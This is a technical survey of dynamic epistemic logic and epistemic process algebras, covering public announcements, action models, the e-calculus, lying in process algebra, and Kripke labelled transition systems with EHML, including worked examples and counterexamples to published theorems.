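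Wang describes PAi and similar methods as "first temporal then epistemic" because they generate the runs before working out which ones each agent can tell apart. The advantage is that the epistemic relations come automatically from local information. The drawback is that PAi cannot express actions that depend on knowledge, such as "i sends m only if i knows that j has k", because whether i knows this depends on relations that exist only after all the runs have been generated. Wang notes that one can build the runs and the relations together, step by step, if every agent can count the steps and the conditions on actions do not concern the future.

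## Updating a model of knowledge when something is said

Unlike PAi, dynamic epistemic logic updates its model of knowledge one event at a time. It takes a Kripke model of what the agents know now and a description of an event, and computes a new one of what they know afterwards. Since a model of knowledge is available at every step, the next event can depend on what an agent knows.

### Announcements that everyone hears

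The simplest event is a public announcement, a true statement that all the agents hear and accept, in full view of one another. It deletes every world where the statement is false, together with the links to and from that world. If M|φ is the model that remains, then

M, w ⊨ [!φ]ψ if and only if M, w ⊨ φ implies M|φ, w ⊨ ψ.

The formula [!φ]ψ means "after a truthful announcement of φ, ψ holds". It is trivially true where φ is false, because nobody can truthfully announce φ there.

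The standard example is the muddy children puzzle. Ann and Bob have mud on their foreheads, and Carol does not. Each child sees the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward. Nobody moves. He repeats the request, and Ann and Bob step forward.

A world is a string of three digits for Ann, Bob and Carol, with 1 for muddy, so the actual world is 110. Each child confuses two worlds if they differ only in that child's digit. Van Eijck and van Ditmarsch give the model after each round:

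| What happens | Worlds that remain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The children look at one another | 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | 8 |
| Father announces that at least one is muddy | all except 000 | 7 |
| First request: nobody steps forward | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 4 |
| Second request: Ann and Bob step forward | 110 | 1 |

In world 100, Ann would see two clean foreheads. With 000 gone, she would know that she was muddy and would step forward at the first request. Nobody does, so 100 disappears, and 010 and 001 disappear for the same reason. Ann could not tell 110 from 010, but 010 is now gone, so she knows that she is muddy. Bob knows that he is muddy too, because 100 is gone. Carol still cannot tell 110 from 111. But in 111 nobody would step forward at the second request, so when Ann and Bob do, she learns that she is clean.

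The father's announcement matters even though every child can already see a muddy forehead. Before he speaks, Ann cannot rule out 010, and in 010 Bob could not rule out 000, so it is not common knowledge that somebody is muddy. Without the announcement, no child would know their own state in any of the eight worlds, so seeing everyone stand still would not rule out any worlds.

One can also evaluate an announcement without building the new model, by using equivalences such as

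[!φ]K_i ψ ↔ (φ → K_i[!φ]ψ).

The right-hand side moves the announcement inside the knowledge operator. Repeating such steps moves it down to the basic facts, where it can be dropped because an announcement does not change those facts. Every formula without common knowledge therefore has an equivalent in plain epistemic logic.

### Statements that become false when announced

Suppose a coin shows heads, Bob has not seen it, and someone tells him: "It is heads, and you do not know it." This has the form p ∧ ¬K_Bob p, and it is true. The announcement removes the tails world, so Bob now knows that the coin shows heads, and the second half of the statement has become false. The formula

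[!(p ∧ ¬K_Bob p)]¬(p ∧ ¬K_Bob p)

is valid. Logicians call such statements Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

The muddy children are another example. When nobody steps forward at the first request, their silence amounts to an announcement that no child knows whether they are muddy. The announcement is true at that moment, but it immediately becomes false because Ann and Bob learn from it whether they are muddy.

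A verifier therefore cannot assume that a truthful message φ always leaves its recipient knowing φ. The assumption can fail when φ says that somebody does *not* know something. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Baltag and Renne, 2016) describes a class of formulas for which the assumption is safe. The class includes everything built from basic facts and their negations with "and", "or", K_i and common knowledge. Announcing a formula of this kind also makes it common knowledge.

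### Events that look different to different agents

Most messages are not public. In 1998, Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced action models, which represent uncertainty about events the way Kripke models represent uncertainty about worlds. An action model has a finite set of possible events and, for each agent i, a relation R_i from each event to the events that i considers possible when it occurs. Each event e has a precondition pre(e), a formula that must be true for e to happen. Many versions add postconditions for events that change the facts. The postcondition post(e,p) is a formula whose truth value before e becomes the truth value of p after it. If e does not affect p, post(e,p) is p.

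The product update combines a Kripke model M with an action model E:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w,e) for which M, w ⊨ pre(e).
- (w,e) R_i (v,f) holds if and only if w R_i v in M and e R_i f in E.
- p is true at (w,e) if and only if M, w ⊨ post(e,p).

By the second clause, an agent can distinguish two outcomes if it could distinguish either the worlds they came from or the events that produced them. A public announcement of φ is the special case with a single event, which has precondition φ and which every agent recognises.

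Van Eijck and van Ditmarsch illustrate factual change with a bucket of water, which the father empties over Ann just after his first announcement. The event's precondition is ⊤, which is always true, and its postcondition makes "Ann is muddy" false. All seven worlds and their links remain, but Ann is clean in each world. She now steps forward at every request, whatever she saw on Bob's forehead, so Bob learns nothing from her. The first two requests eliminate three of the seven worlds, but they do not separate 110 from 100, and Bob never finds out that he is muddy.

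Private messages lead to mistaken beliefs. Suppose neither Ann nor Bob has seen the coin, so neither can tell world h from world t. Someone then secretly tells Ann that it shows heads, and Bob suspects nothing. The action model, which follows Baltag and Renne's example, has two events. In e, Ann learns that the coin shows heads, so pre(e) = heads. In n, nothing happens, so pre(n) = ⊤. Whichever event occurs, Ann recognises it and Bob considers only n possible.

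Of the four pairs, (t,e) drops out because its precondition is false. The product update gives:

| World | Ann considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| (h,e), the actual world | (h,e) | (h,n), (t,n) |
| (h,n) | (h,n), (t,n) | (h,n), (t,n) |
| (t,n) | (h,n), (t,n) | (h,n), (t,n) |

K_Ann heads is true at (h,e). Bob considers only (h,n) and (t,n) possible, and Ann does not know how the coin fell in either, so K_Bob ¬K_Ann heads is also true there. Bob is wrong about Ann, so K_Bob now expresses belief rather than knowledge.

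Bob's relation is no longer an equivalence. It does not link (h,e) to itself, so it is not reflexive, and the truth principle of S5 fails. It is not symmetric either, since it leads from (h,e) to (h,n) but not back. It is still transitive and Euclidean, so Bob is right about his own beliefs even though he is mistaken about Ann's. Baltag and Renne state the general rule that a product update preserves each of reflexivity, transitivity and the Euclidean property if both the Kripke model and the action model have it. Here Bob's relation in the action model is not reflexive at e. The resulting logic of belief, KD45, replaces the truth principle with the weaker requirement that an agent always considers at least one world possible.

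Even this demand can fail at the next step. If somebody now publicly announces that Ann knows the coin shows heads, the announcement removes both worlds that Bob considered possible. He is left with none, so K_Bob φ is trivially true for every φ, including contradictions. Baltag and Renne describe a remedy in which each agent ranks worlds by plausibility and, when the most plausible ones turn out to be impossible, falls back on the next most plausible.

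### The e-calculus: processes that send facts

An action model describes one event but does not determine which event comes next. *An extension of process calculus for asynchronous communications between agents* (Xing, 2023) presents the e-calculus, in which a process determines the next event. The e-calculus builds on the pi-calculus, an extension of CCS in which processes can send one another channel names and thus change who is connected to whom. The e-calculus also lets processes send basic facts.

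The notation [P]_A stands for an agent A whose behaviour follows the process P, and ∥ puts agents side by side. Such a system always runs together with a Kripke model and its actual world. Its rules work as follows:

- Steps that do not involve facts, such as sending a channel name, follow the pi-calculus and leave the Kripke model unchanged.
- An agent A can send the fact q only if K_A q is true in the current model.
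- If A sends q and B receives it on the same channel, both processes advance and a product update changes the model.
- If B receives q from outside the system, only B's process advances, and the update makes B believe q.

The update for a message q from A to B uses three events. The actual event, s, has the precondition K_A q (A knows q). A and B take the event to be s_q, with precondition q, while everyone else takes it to be s_⊤, in which nothing happens. Afterward, A and B have common knowledge of q, and the others believe that nothing was sent.

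One of Xing's examples has Ann pass a fact p first to Bob and then to Carol:

[b̄p.c̄p.0]_Ann ∥ [b(x).0]_Bob ∥ [c(y).0]_Carol

Let p be "the coin shows heads", and suppose all three know that only Ann has seen the coin. At first, only channel b has both a sender and a receiver ready, so Ann sends p to Bob. Ann's process is then c̄p.0, Bob's is finished, and Ann can send p to Carol. By the end, all three believe p. But Bob missed the second message and Carol missed the first, so each still believes that the other doesn't know how the coin fell, and Ann knows that both are mistaken.

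A drawback of distinguishing s from s_q is that Bob learns p, but not that Ann must have known p to send it. If he was unsure whether she had looked at the coin, her message should settle this, but the update keeps worlds in which she never looked because it only checks whether p is true in them. However, the updates are easy to reason about. Xing proves that sending the same fact again changes nothing, and that two messages that are both currently possible have the same effect in either order. The proofs rely on the events agents consider possible having only ⊤ or basic facts as preconditions. Moore sentences do not arise because agents cannot send statements about knowledge.

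Facts that arrive from outside are less reliable because their actual event has the precondition ⊤. An agent can therefore receive q when q is false, and it will believe q.

Xing models delayed delivery without a new kind of update by building a store out of processes. One agent receives facts from an external source and passes them to a manager, which puts each fact in a cell with a newly created channel name. For first-in-first-out delivery, each cell also contains the name of the next one. A reader starts at the head of the chain, collects a fact, and follows that name to the next cell.

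Xing's first version of this chain has two faults typical of concurrent programs. The manager can start on another cell before filling the current one, which leaves gaps in the chain. A reader can also intercept a cell's name while the manager is still linking that cell into the chain. The corrected version waits for a signal that each fact is in place and gives every cell a second name used only for reading. In the version that delivers facts in arbitrary order, the cells have no links, and each cell opens each reader's personal channel once, so no reader reads the same cell twice.

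The delay therefore comes entirely from the processes. Each reading is a private exchange between the manager and one reader. If neither Bob nor Carol knows a fact at the start and both then read it, each still believes that the other doesn't know it. With a real mailing list, Bob would at least suspect that Carol had read the message too.

### A process algebra with lies

In the e-calculus, an agent can send only what it believes. *Telling Lies in Process Algebra* (Mousavi and Varshosaz, 2018) returns to PAi's method of deriving beliefs from histories and adapts it to deception. An action now has the form (a,f), where the function f specifies what each agent perceives when a happens. If f(a,i) = a, agent i perceives the action correctly. If f(a,i) is another action b, i is deceived, and if it is τ, i notices nothing.

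The agents are credulous: whoever perceives b takes b to have happened. Let π ⇢_i π′ mean that after the history π, agent i considers π′ possible. The empty history leads to itself, and if π ⇢_i π′ already holds, then:

- π followed by (a,f) leads to π′ followed by (b,f′), for any f′, if f(a,i) = b. Mousavi and Varshosaz use separate rules for the truth (b = a) and for lies.
- π followed by (a,f) leads to π′ if f(a,i) = τ.
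- π leads to π′ followed by (a,f′) if f′(a,i) = τ.
- An occurrence of τ itself can be added to either history.

As in PAi, only histories that the protocol can produce count.

Their example is a betting game. Ann bets on heads and Bob on tails. Ann tosses a coin in secret and announces a result. If she announces tails, she loses her stake. If she announces heads, Bob can pass and lose his, or raise the stake and demand to see the coin. In one version Ann lies only when the coin shows tails, so the first step is

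(heads, f) + (tails, f) + (tails, g),

where f shows everyone the truth, and g shows tails to Ann but heads to Bob.

| What happens | What Bob perceives | What Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| (heads, f) | heads | (heads, f) |
| (tails, f) | tails | (tails, f), (tails, g) |
| (tails, g) | heads | (heads, f) |

The third row describes a successful lie. Mousavi and Varshosaz check three properties in a logic that resembles Eµ but uses belief instead of knowledge. Ann can deceive Bob, as expected. After Bob challenges her, he has a belief about the coin. The third property, that Bob has no belief about the coin after he passes, turns out to be false, because he believes it shows heads.

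If Ann lied and Bob challenges, he wins. But no run contains both heads and a win for Bob, so he has no possible history left. Mousavi and Varshosaz interpret this as Bob detecting the lie. Formally, however, he believes everything, as in the public announcement example where he lost all his possible worlds. The logic cannot express that he now believes the coin shows tails.

The second row shows another problem. After an honest announcement of tails, Bob considers (tails, g) possible, but in that history he would believe heads. He therefore believes tails without believing that he believes it. Mousavi and Varshosaz prove that KD45 is guaranteed, and such results are ruled out, if every run leaves each agent with a history it considers possible and the perception functions fit together. The functions fit together if any agent who ever perceives b also perceives b whenever b really happens,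 and nobody perceives τ as anything else. Bob breaks this rule because he perceives a real tails as tails under f and as heads under g. If Ann always announced heads, the first step would be (heads, f) + (tails, g), which satisfies the rule.

The modeller writes only the process and the perception functions, and the rules produce all the relations between histories. Mousavi and Varshosaz acknowledge that this is less expressive than action models, which can link events in any way. To make Bob doubt what he hears, for example, an action model needs only a link from "Ann truthfully announces heads" to "Ann lies". In the process algebra, Bob never doubts an action he perceives, so the modeller must hide the toss from him and add the announcement as a separate public action. The process algebra also lacks PAi's neutral appearances. If two different actions both look like "whisper" to Bob, he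 considers only histories in which an action named "whisper" really occurred, whereas in PAi he would confuse the two actions with each other.

Mousavi and Varshosaz also add a process that continues as P only if agent i believes ψ. They restrict ψ to statements about the past, to exclude paradoxical processes such as "do a if i believes that a is impossible". This restriction is not enough when actions can be hidden. If Bob does not notice a, the process "do a if Bob believes that a has not happened" has no consistent transition system. If a can happen, Bob cannot rule out at the start that it already has, so the condition fails and a cannot happen. If a cannot happen, Bob believes that it has not happened, so the condition holds and a can happen. Wang's requirement that every agent be able to count the steps excludes this case.

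### From updates back to histories

Product updates and histories describe much the same thing. *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Pacuit, 2007) starts from a Kripke model and a protocol, here a set of permitted sequences of events. It applies each sequence by repeated product update and keeps every intermediate model. A world in the nth model is an initial world followed by n events, which makes it a history. The histories form a forest, with one tree for each initial world.

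In their example, P and Q hold at world s, P, Q and R at t, P and R at u, and Q and R at v. The protocol permits an announcement of P, followed by an announcement of either Q or R. Announcing P leaves s, t and u. Announcing Q next leaves s and t, while announcing R instead leaves t and u. The forest therefore has 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 histories. R is true at t from the start, but nobody may announce it before P.

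A true announcement is therefore no longer always possible, so the equivalence for [!φ]K_i ψ given earlier fails. Van Benthem and colleagues replace it with a version that also requires the protocol to permit the announcement. They prove that the resulting axioms are complete for conversations under such protocols.

They also characterise the models of histories that product updates can generate. Provided that events do not change basic facts, these are the models with four properties:

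- **Synchronicity:** an agent can confuse two histories only if they have the same length.
- **Perfect recall:** if an agent confuses two histories now, it also confused them one event earlier.
- **No miracles:** if an agent confuses two histories, and two events that it has failed to tell apart elsewhere in the same situation extend them, it still confuses the results.
- **Bisimulation invariance:** if two histories in the same situation agree on the basic facts and on everything the agents know, any event that can follow one can follow the other.

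The last property holds because preconditions are epistemic formulas, which cannot distinguish bisimilar worlds. The proof may need infinitely long preconditions if the models are infinite.

Synchronicity holds because each product update moves every agent forward by one event, even an agent who believes that nothing happened. A PAi agent who misses an action can confuse a history with a longer one, so product updates cannot generate that model with one update per action.

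## A transition system with a model of knowledge in every state

In PAi and in models built by product update, every event adds to a history, so the model keeps growing. A Kripke labelled transition system (KLTS) instead attaches a complete model of knowledge to each state of an LTS. The process can then return to an earlier state, so a finite graph can describe a system that runs forever. Aldini (2024) introduced KLTSs in *A Process Algebraic Framework for Multi-Agent Dynamic Epistemic Systems*, and Aldini and Fusco later developed their theory.

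### Two facts, two agents, two states

A KLTS has a set At of basic facts. A possible world is a subset of At, made up of the facts that are true in that world. Two facts p and q give four worlds: {p,q}, {p}, {q} and the empty set ∅, where both are false. Every state has the same worlds, but each state s has its own relation r(i,s) for each agent i. This relation links the worlds that i cannot tell apart while the system is in s, and it is an equivalence relation, as S5 requires. A valuation v gives the actual world v(s) of each state.

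Suppose Ann has tossed a coin and looked at it, and Bob has written down a bet that she has not seen. Let p be "the coin shows heads" and q be "Bob has bet on heads", and let both be true. Ann tells Bob how the coin fell, and she may repeat the message any number of times. The transition system needs only two states, s before her first message and t after it. One arrow labelled "tell" leads from s to t, and another leads from t to itself.

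| State | Actual world | Groups of worlds Ann cannot tell apart | Groups of worlds Bob cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | {p,q} | {p,q} and {p}; {q} and ∅ | {p,q} and {q}; {p} and ∅ |
| t | {p,q} | {p,q} and {p}; {q} and ∅ | none: he can tell all four apart |

At s, Ann considers {p,q} and {p} possible. The coin shows heads in both, so K_Ann p is true. Bob considers {p,q} and {q} possible, and p fails in {q}, so K_Bob p is false. At t, Bob considers only the actual world possible, so he knows p and q and can work out that he has won, which Ann still doesn't know.

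The definition of a KLTS does not connect the relations at t with those at s. A modeller could let Ann forget the coin between s and t, or let her learn q from her own message. Aldini and Fusco use the rules of their process language to calculate the new relations after each step. The number of worlds is also a concern, since n facts give 2ⁿ worlds in every state, or more than a billion for 30 facts.

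### Knowledge inside, actions outside

The logic for these models is epistemic Hennessy-Milner logic (EHML). It has two layers of formulas:

- Inner formulas: ψ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | K_i ψ
- Outer formulas: φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨a⟩φ | ⌈ψ⌉

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mark an inner formula within an outer one. Aldini's first version, called Kripke Temporal logic, had the same layers but no brackets.

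An outer formula is true or false at a state, and an inner formula at a world within a state. Let M_s be the Kripke model attached to s. One truth condition joins the two layers:

M, s ⊨ ⌈ψ⌉ if and only if M_s, v(s) ⊨ ψ.

To evaluate ⌈ψ⌉ at s, one therefore evaluates ψ at the actual world of s by the ordinary rules of epistemic logic. The evaluation stays inside M_s because K_i leads only from one world of M_s to another.

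The formula ⟨tell⟩⌈K_Bob p⌉ means that after Ann's message, Bob knows that the coin shows heads. It is true at s if a tell-arrow leads from s to a state where ⌈K_Bob p⌉ holds. The only tell-arrow from s leads to t. By the joining condition, ⌈K_Bob p⌉ holds at t exactly when K_Bob p holds at {p,q} in M_t. It does, because Bob's relation links {p,q} only to itself there, so the formula is true at s. ⟨tell⟩⌈K_Ann K_Bob p⌉ is also true at s, because Bob knows p in both worlds that Ann considers possible at t.

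The brackets can move past "not" and "and" without changing the truth of a formula. For example, ⌈¬K_Bob p⌉ is equivalent to ¬⌈K_Bob p⌉. They make no difference around a basic fact, so ⌈p⌉ is equivalent to p.

### What an agent knows about the next step

Knowledge formulas may occur inside action formulas, but not the other way round, so the grammar excludes K_Ann⟨tell⟩⌈K_Bob p⌉, "Ann knows that she can tell Bob and that he will then know". The epistemic mu-calculus Eµ of Dechesne and colleagues has a single layer, so K_i can precede any formula.

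| Statement | In EHML | In Eµ |
|---|---|---|
| After a, agent i can know ψ | ⟨a⟩⌈K_i ψ⌉ | ⟨a⟩K_i ψ |
| Agent i knows that a is possible | no formula | K_i⟨a⟩true |
| Agent i knows that j will know ψ after a | no formula | K_i[a]K_j ψ |
| Agent i can eventually come to know ψ | no formula | μX.(K_i ψ ∨ ⟨−⟩X) |

Aldini and Fusco chose the two layers because they think agents in a nondeterministic system should not know how it will evolve. They contrast EHML in this respect with the logic of Knight and colleagues.

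But a logic can express K_i⟨a⟩φ without the formula being true. In the PAi example, agent 1 secretly chooses a, b or c, and d can follow only a. If she has just chosen a, she knows that d is now possible, but agent 2 doesn't, so ¬K_2⟨d⟩true holds. Eµ can express both facts, whereas the layering of EHML excludes statements of both knowledge and ignorance about the future.

A better reason for the layering is that the worlds of a KLTS are sets of facts, with no outgoing transitions. Ann considers {p} possible at s, but the LTS does not determine what "tell" would do if {p} were the actual world, so K_Ann⟨tell⟩φ has no obvious truth condition. In an ALTS, an agent's relation links states of the process, which do have outgoing transitions.

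A modeller can partly work around this by adding a basic fact such as "Ann can send a message". Ann can know that fact like any other, but the modeller must then keep it consistent with the transitions.

### The same facts with different knowledge

States s and t have the same actual world, {p,q}, and differ only in what Bob knows. A KLTS can represent both situations, but it cannot represent an agent who is unsure which of them is the actual one, because an agent's relation links only worlds within one state.

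Suppose Carol saw Ann whisper something to Bob and wonders whether it was about the coin. At t, she should then be unsure whether Bob knows how the coin fell. But Bob can tell all four worlds apart at t, so in each of them he knows whether p is true. Carol therefore knows that Bob knows whether p is true, whatever relation the modeller gives her at t.

A KLTS state has only one world for each combination of facts, so with a single fact p, "the coin shows heads", it has just two worlds, {p} and ∅. These can't represent the case where Ann has looked at the coin and Bob is unsure whether she did. If Ann's relation links the two worlds, she doesn't know how the coin fell in either. If it doesn't link them, she knows in both, so Bob knows that she knows. The four-world model at the beginning handled this case with two heads worlds and two tails worlds.

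Agents can be unsure about one another's knowledge if that knowledge depends on a fact. Adding a fact l, "Ann has looked", therefore solves the problem. The four worlds {p,l}, {l}, {p} and ∅ now match those of the earlier model, and each agent can have the same relation as in that model.

*Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) proves that this remedy always works for finite S5 models. The proof uses knowledge structures, in which each world is an assignment of truth values to variables and each agent observes some of the variables. It gives each agent i new variables that take the same values in two worlds exactly when i cannot tell those worlds apart. The resulting structure satisfies the same formulas about the original facts as the original model, including formulas with common knowledge. If i's relation divides the worlds into k groups, i needs about log₂ k new variables.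 In a KLTS, the modeller would also have to separate the worlds that match one in the original model from those that don't.

Each new fact doubles the number of worlds, and the modeller must anticipate what the agents might be unsure about. If Ann wonders whether Bob saw her look, the modeller has to add another fact. *Boolean Observation Games* (2022) discusses a logic of games that takes this approach to its conclusion, with variables for who observes what, who observes that observation, and so on. The paper describes this as ingenious but somewhat forced, since the variables hard-code the agents' observations of one another.

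### Completeness

Aldini and Fusco provide axioms for EHML. Outer formulas follow the usual axioms of HML, bracketed formulas follow those of S5, and three further rules move or remove brackets. Their completeness theorem states that a formula is provable from these axioms exactly when it is true in every state of every model.

The proof builds on the known theorems for HML and S5. It replaces each bracketed formula with a new basic fact to produce a formula of plain HML. If this formula is not provable in HML, some LTS makes it false. The replacement alone is not enough, because ⌈K_i p → p⌉ becomes a basic fact r, which can be false even though the original cannot. Aldini and Fusco therefore show that a formula is provable in EHML exactly when HML can derive it from bracketed S5 theorems and formulas that the bracket rules produce from them. The proof must then show that every true formula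 has such a derivation.

However, the proof assumes that every S5 model can be attached to a state, which the limit of one world per combination of facts prevents. If p is the only fact, the formula

⌈(K_Ann p ∨ K_Ann ¬p) → K_Bob(K_Ann p ∨ K_Ann ¬p)⌉

is true in every KLTS, by the argument about the two worlds {p} and ∅. But it is not a theorem of S5, because it fails in the four-world coin model, so the axioms cannot prove it. Similar counterexamples exist for any finite set of facts if there are at least two agents. An infinite set of facts avoids the problem. Any one formula mentions only finitely many of them, which leaves enough others to label the worlds of a finite S5 model.

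### Deciding whether a formula is always true

Aldini and Fusco also give an algorithm for deciding whether a formula is provable:

1. Replace the bracketed formulas with new facts and test the result in HML. If HML proves it, the answer is yes.
2. Otherwise, move the brackets inward until each pair encloses a single formula of the form K_i ψ, and replace any that S5 proves with ⊤.
3. Widen the remaining brackets to take in the next "not" or "and", and test their contents in S5 again. Repeat until no brackets can widen.
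4. Replace any bracketed formulas that are left with new facts and test the result in HML.

This correctly accepts ⌈K_i p⌉ → p, because widening the brackets gives ⌈K_i p → p⌉, which S5 proves. But it gives the wrong answer for

⟨a⟩⌈K_i p⌉ → ⟨a⟩p.

This formula follows from the axioms and is always true, since p holds wherever i knows p. But the brackets cannot move past ⟨a⟩, so the last step tests ⟨a⟩r → ⟨a⟩p, where r is an arbitrary fact unrelated to p. The algorithm therefore rejects the formula.

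EHML is still decidable, because a different procedure avoids the error. The procedure lists the basic facts and bracketed formulas in φ and goes through every combination of truth values for them. It uses S5 to discard contradictory combinations, such as K_i p true and p false. A decision procedure for HML can then determine whether some LTS makes φ false while every state has one of the remaining combinations. If the set of facts is finite, a search through the finitely many Kripke models that a state can have replaces the S5 test.

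Checking a formula in a given finite KLTS is much simpler. The algorithm evaluates every bracketed formula at every state, records the results as new basic facts, and passes the rest of the formula to an ordinary HML model checker.

### When two states count as the same

In the example, both s and t allow an endless series of "tell" actions, and both have the actual world {p,q}. As states of an ordinary LTS with basic facts, they are bisimilar. But ⌈K_Bob p⌉ is false at s and true at t, so EHML needs a stricter notion of bisimulation. Aldini and Fusco set three conditions for linking two states:

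- They have the same actual world.
- Each can match every step of the other, and the matching steps lead to linked states.
- A second bisimulation, between the worlds of the two attached Kripke models, links their actual worlds.

The second bisimulation can pair a world only with itself, because paired worlds must agree on all the facts. The third condition therefore means that every world reachable from the actual world through the agents' relations has the same links in both models. States s and t fail this condition because Bob's relation links {p,q} to {q} at s but not at t.

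Aldini and Fusco require this second bisimulation to be an equivalence relation on the worlds. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict, because it also covers worlds that nobody considers possible, even indirectly. Let t* be a copy of t in which Bob cannot tell {q} from ∅. From {p,q}, Ann's relation leads only to {p} and back, and Bob's adds no other worlds, so no formula can distinguish t from t*, but the literal definition does. The theorem below needs the second bisimulation to cover only the worlds that one can reach.

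With that correction, two states of an image-finite model satisfy the same EHML formulas exactly when they are bisimilar. A model is image-finite if each state has finitely many successors for each action and each agent considers finitely many worlds possible. The second condition always holds if At is finite. Aldini stated the theorem without proof in 2024, and Aldini and Fusco prove it by extending the Hennessy-Milner argument to the agents' relations, where ⌈¬K_i ¬ψ⌉ is used in place of ⟨a⟩ψ.

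This result would still hold with distributed knowledge, unlike the corresponding result for ordinary Kripke models. The earlier counterexample used a ring with two heads worlds and two tails worlds, which cannot occur in a KLTS where heads is the only fact.

### Reaching knowledge after any number of steps

Like HML, EHML has no fixed points. It can express that Bob knows p after one message or after three, but not that he will know it eventually. Aldini and Fusco add an operator ◇ for this in a case study based on the board game Cluedo. ◇φ holds at a state if φ holds there or if some action leads to a state where ◇φ holds.

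This definition does not settle whether ◇⌈K_Ann q⌉ holds at t when t is on a loop. Ann does not know q at t, and the only arrow from t leads back to t. Under the definition, the formula holds at t if and only if it holds at t, so true and false are both consistent with it. The intended meaning is the least fixed point, as for ◇ in Eµ, so the formula is false at t.

They also add an operator □, where □φ holds at a state if φ holds there and *some* action leads to a state where □φ holds. The intended meaning is the greatest fixed point, νX.(φ ∧ ⟨−⟩X). This is weaker than the usual "always", νX.(φ ∧ [−]X), because φ need only hold along one endless path. In the case study, they find that a player can learn the secret, and also that □φ holds when φ is "no player knows the secret". These results are compatible because they concern different paths.

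The completeness and decidability theorems do not cover these operators, but model checking extends to them easily. Once the algorithm has recorded the bracketed formulas as basic facts, a mu-calculus model checker can evaluate any fixed points in the outer layer.

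## A process language in which communication changes knowledge

In Aldini and Fusco's process language, the modeller writes a process for each agent and chooses the initial relations in the KLTS. The rules of the language then determine the relations in every later state. Aldini published the first version in 2024, in which each message had one receiver. Aldini and Fusco then added broadcasts and actions that depend on knowledge.

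### Processes, agents and pools

A process is 0, a choice between actions that each lead to a further process, or a named process, which may refer to itself. The language can therefore describe a server that answers requests forever, which PAi cannot. Actions take four forms:

- [ψ]b performs b, provided that the agent knows ψ. If ψ is ⊤, one writes just b.
- ā(J, ψ) sends the formula ψ on channel a to every agent in the group J.
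- a(y, f) receives on channel a, where y stands for the sender and f for the formula.
- set(p, w) gives the fact p the value w, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.

Here ψ can be any inner formula of EHML, the two-layered logic of KLTSs. Agents can therefore send statements about knowledge, whereas agents in the e-calculus can send only basic facts.

An agent is a process with a name. A pool consists of several agents, an equivalence relation between worlds for each agent, and the set X of currently true facts. Each pool is one state of a KLTS, with X as its actual world. Processes have no parallel operator, so all concurrency is between agents.

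### Acting on what an agent knows

The first rule covers [ψ]b. If K_j ψ holds at the actual world, agent j can perform b. Doing so advances j's process and leaves the facts and relations unchanged.

The guard ψ requires agent j to know ψ, which is stricter than requiring ψ to be true. Suppose j's process offers a choice between [p]go and [¬p]stop. If j does not know whether p is true, it can do neither and has to wait. A modeller who wants j to stop in that case too can write [¬K_j p]stop instead. The rule then requires K_j ¬K_j p, which is equivalent to ¬K_j p in S5. Exactly one of [p]go and [¬K_j p]stop is therefore possible in every state.

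In an example from Xing, a robot A has to lift a table together with whichever of three other robots gets into position first, and it may start its jack only once it knows that a partner is there. The e-calculus tests knowledge only when an agent sends a fact, so Xing places A's next steps after the message that announces a partner. With a guard, the modeller can instead write [q₁]lift, where q₁ means that the first partner is in place. A can then lift once it knows q₁, however it came to know it, including by inference.

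### Sending a formula

Suppose Ann sends ψ to the agents in J. She must know ψ, and every agent in J must be ready to receive on the same channel. They all advance in a single step, labelled τ. The rule deletes each receiver's links between worlds where ψ is true and worlds where it is false. It leaves all other links, including Ann's, unchanged.

The earlier example with the coin and the bet follows this rule. Before Ann's message, Bob's relation links {p,q} with {q}, and {p} with ∅, where p means that the coin shows heads. Each link joins a world with p to a world without it, so both links disappear when Ann sends p, and Bob can then tell all four worlds apart.

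Since Ann knows ψ, it is true at the actual world, and the receivers' remaining links from there lead only to worlds where ψ was true before the message. If ψ concerns only basic facts, it is now common knowledge among the receivers. Aldini and Fusco point out that Moore sentences such as p ∧ ¬K_Bob p are an exception, because sending one to Bob makes it false.

The receivers do not learn that the sender knew ψ. Suppose p means "the coin fell heads" and l means "Ann has looked at the coin". Ann knows how the coin fell only in the worlds where l is true, and Bob cannot tell any of the four worlds apart. Ann has looked, seen heads, and sends p. Bob now considers {p,l} and {p} possible. In {p} Ann has not looked, so Bob does not know that she knows p, even though she had to know p to send it. The e-calculus does better here because its update makes p common knowledge between sender and receiver.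 Bob would then know that Ann knows p, although he would still consider it possible that she never looked.

In Aldini and Fusco's language, the modeller can settle both questions by letting Ann send K_Ann p. She knows this formula too, by positive introspection. K_Ann p is true only at {p,l}, so {p,l} is the only world Bob still considers possible. K_Ann p is then common knowledge between them, because Ann's relation never leads from a world where she knows p to one where she does not.

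### Changing a fact in private

When agent j performs set(p, w), the fact p takes the value w in the actual world, and the rule deletes j's links between worlds that differ on p. The other agents do not see the assignment, so what they knew about p may be out of date. For each of them, the rule links every two worlds that differ only on p. It then applies a closure, which links X to Y whenever X is linked to some world Z and Z is linked to Y.

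Aldini and Fusco state as a theorem that the result is always an equivalence relation. A small example refutes this. Take two facts p and q, and suppose Carol can tell all the worlds apart except ∅ and {q}. When somebody else sets p, the rule adds a link between ∅ and {p} and another between {q} and {p,q}. The worlds now form a chain:

{p} — ∅ — {q} — {p,q}

As printed, the closure runs only once, so it links worlds that are two steps apart ({p} with {q}, and ∅ with {p,q}) but not the ends of the chain, which are three steps apart. Carol's relation therefore links {p} to ∅ and ∅ to {p,q}, but not {p} to {p,q}, so it is not transitive. At {p}, she knows that p and q are not both true. She does not know this at ∅, so at {p} she does not know that she knows it, which S5 rules out. The proof of the theorem does not account for the links that the closure adds.

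Repeating the closure until it adds nothing new gives an equivalence relation, but that relation links all four worlds. If {p} was the actual world, Carol knew before the assignment that q was false. Afterwards she no longer knows this, although q has not changed.

This happens because each combination of facts can have only one world. After the assignment, the world ∅ could have come from {p}, where Carol knew that q was false, or from ∅, where she did not know this. A product update would keep two copies of ∅, one for each origin.

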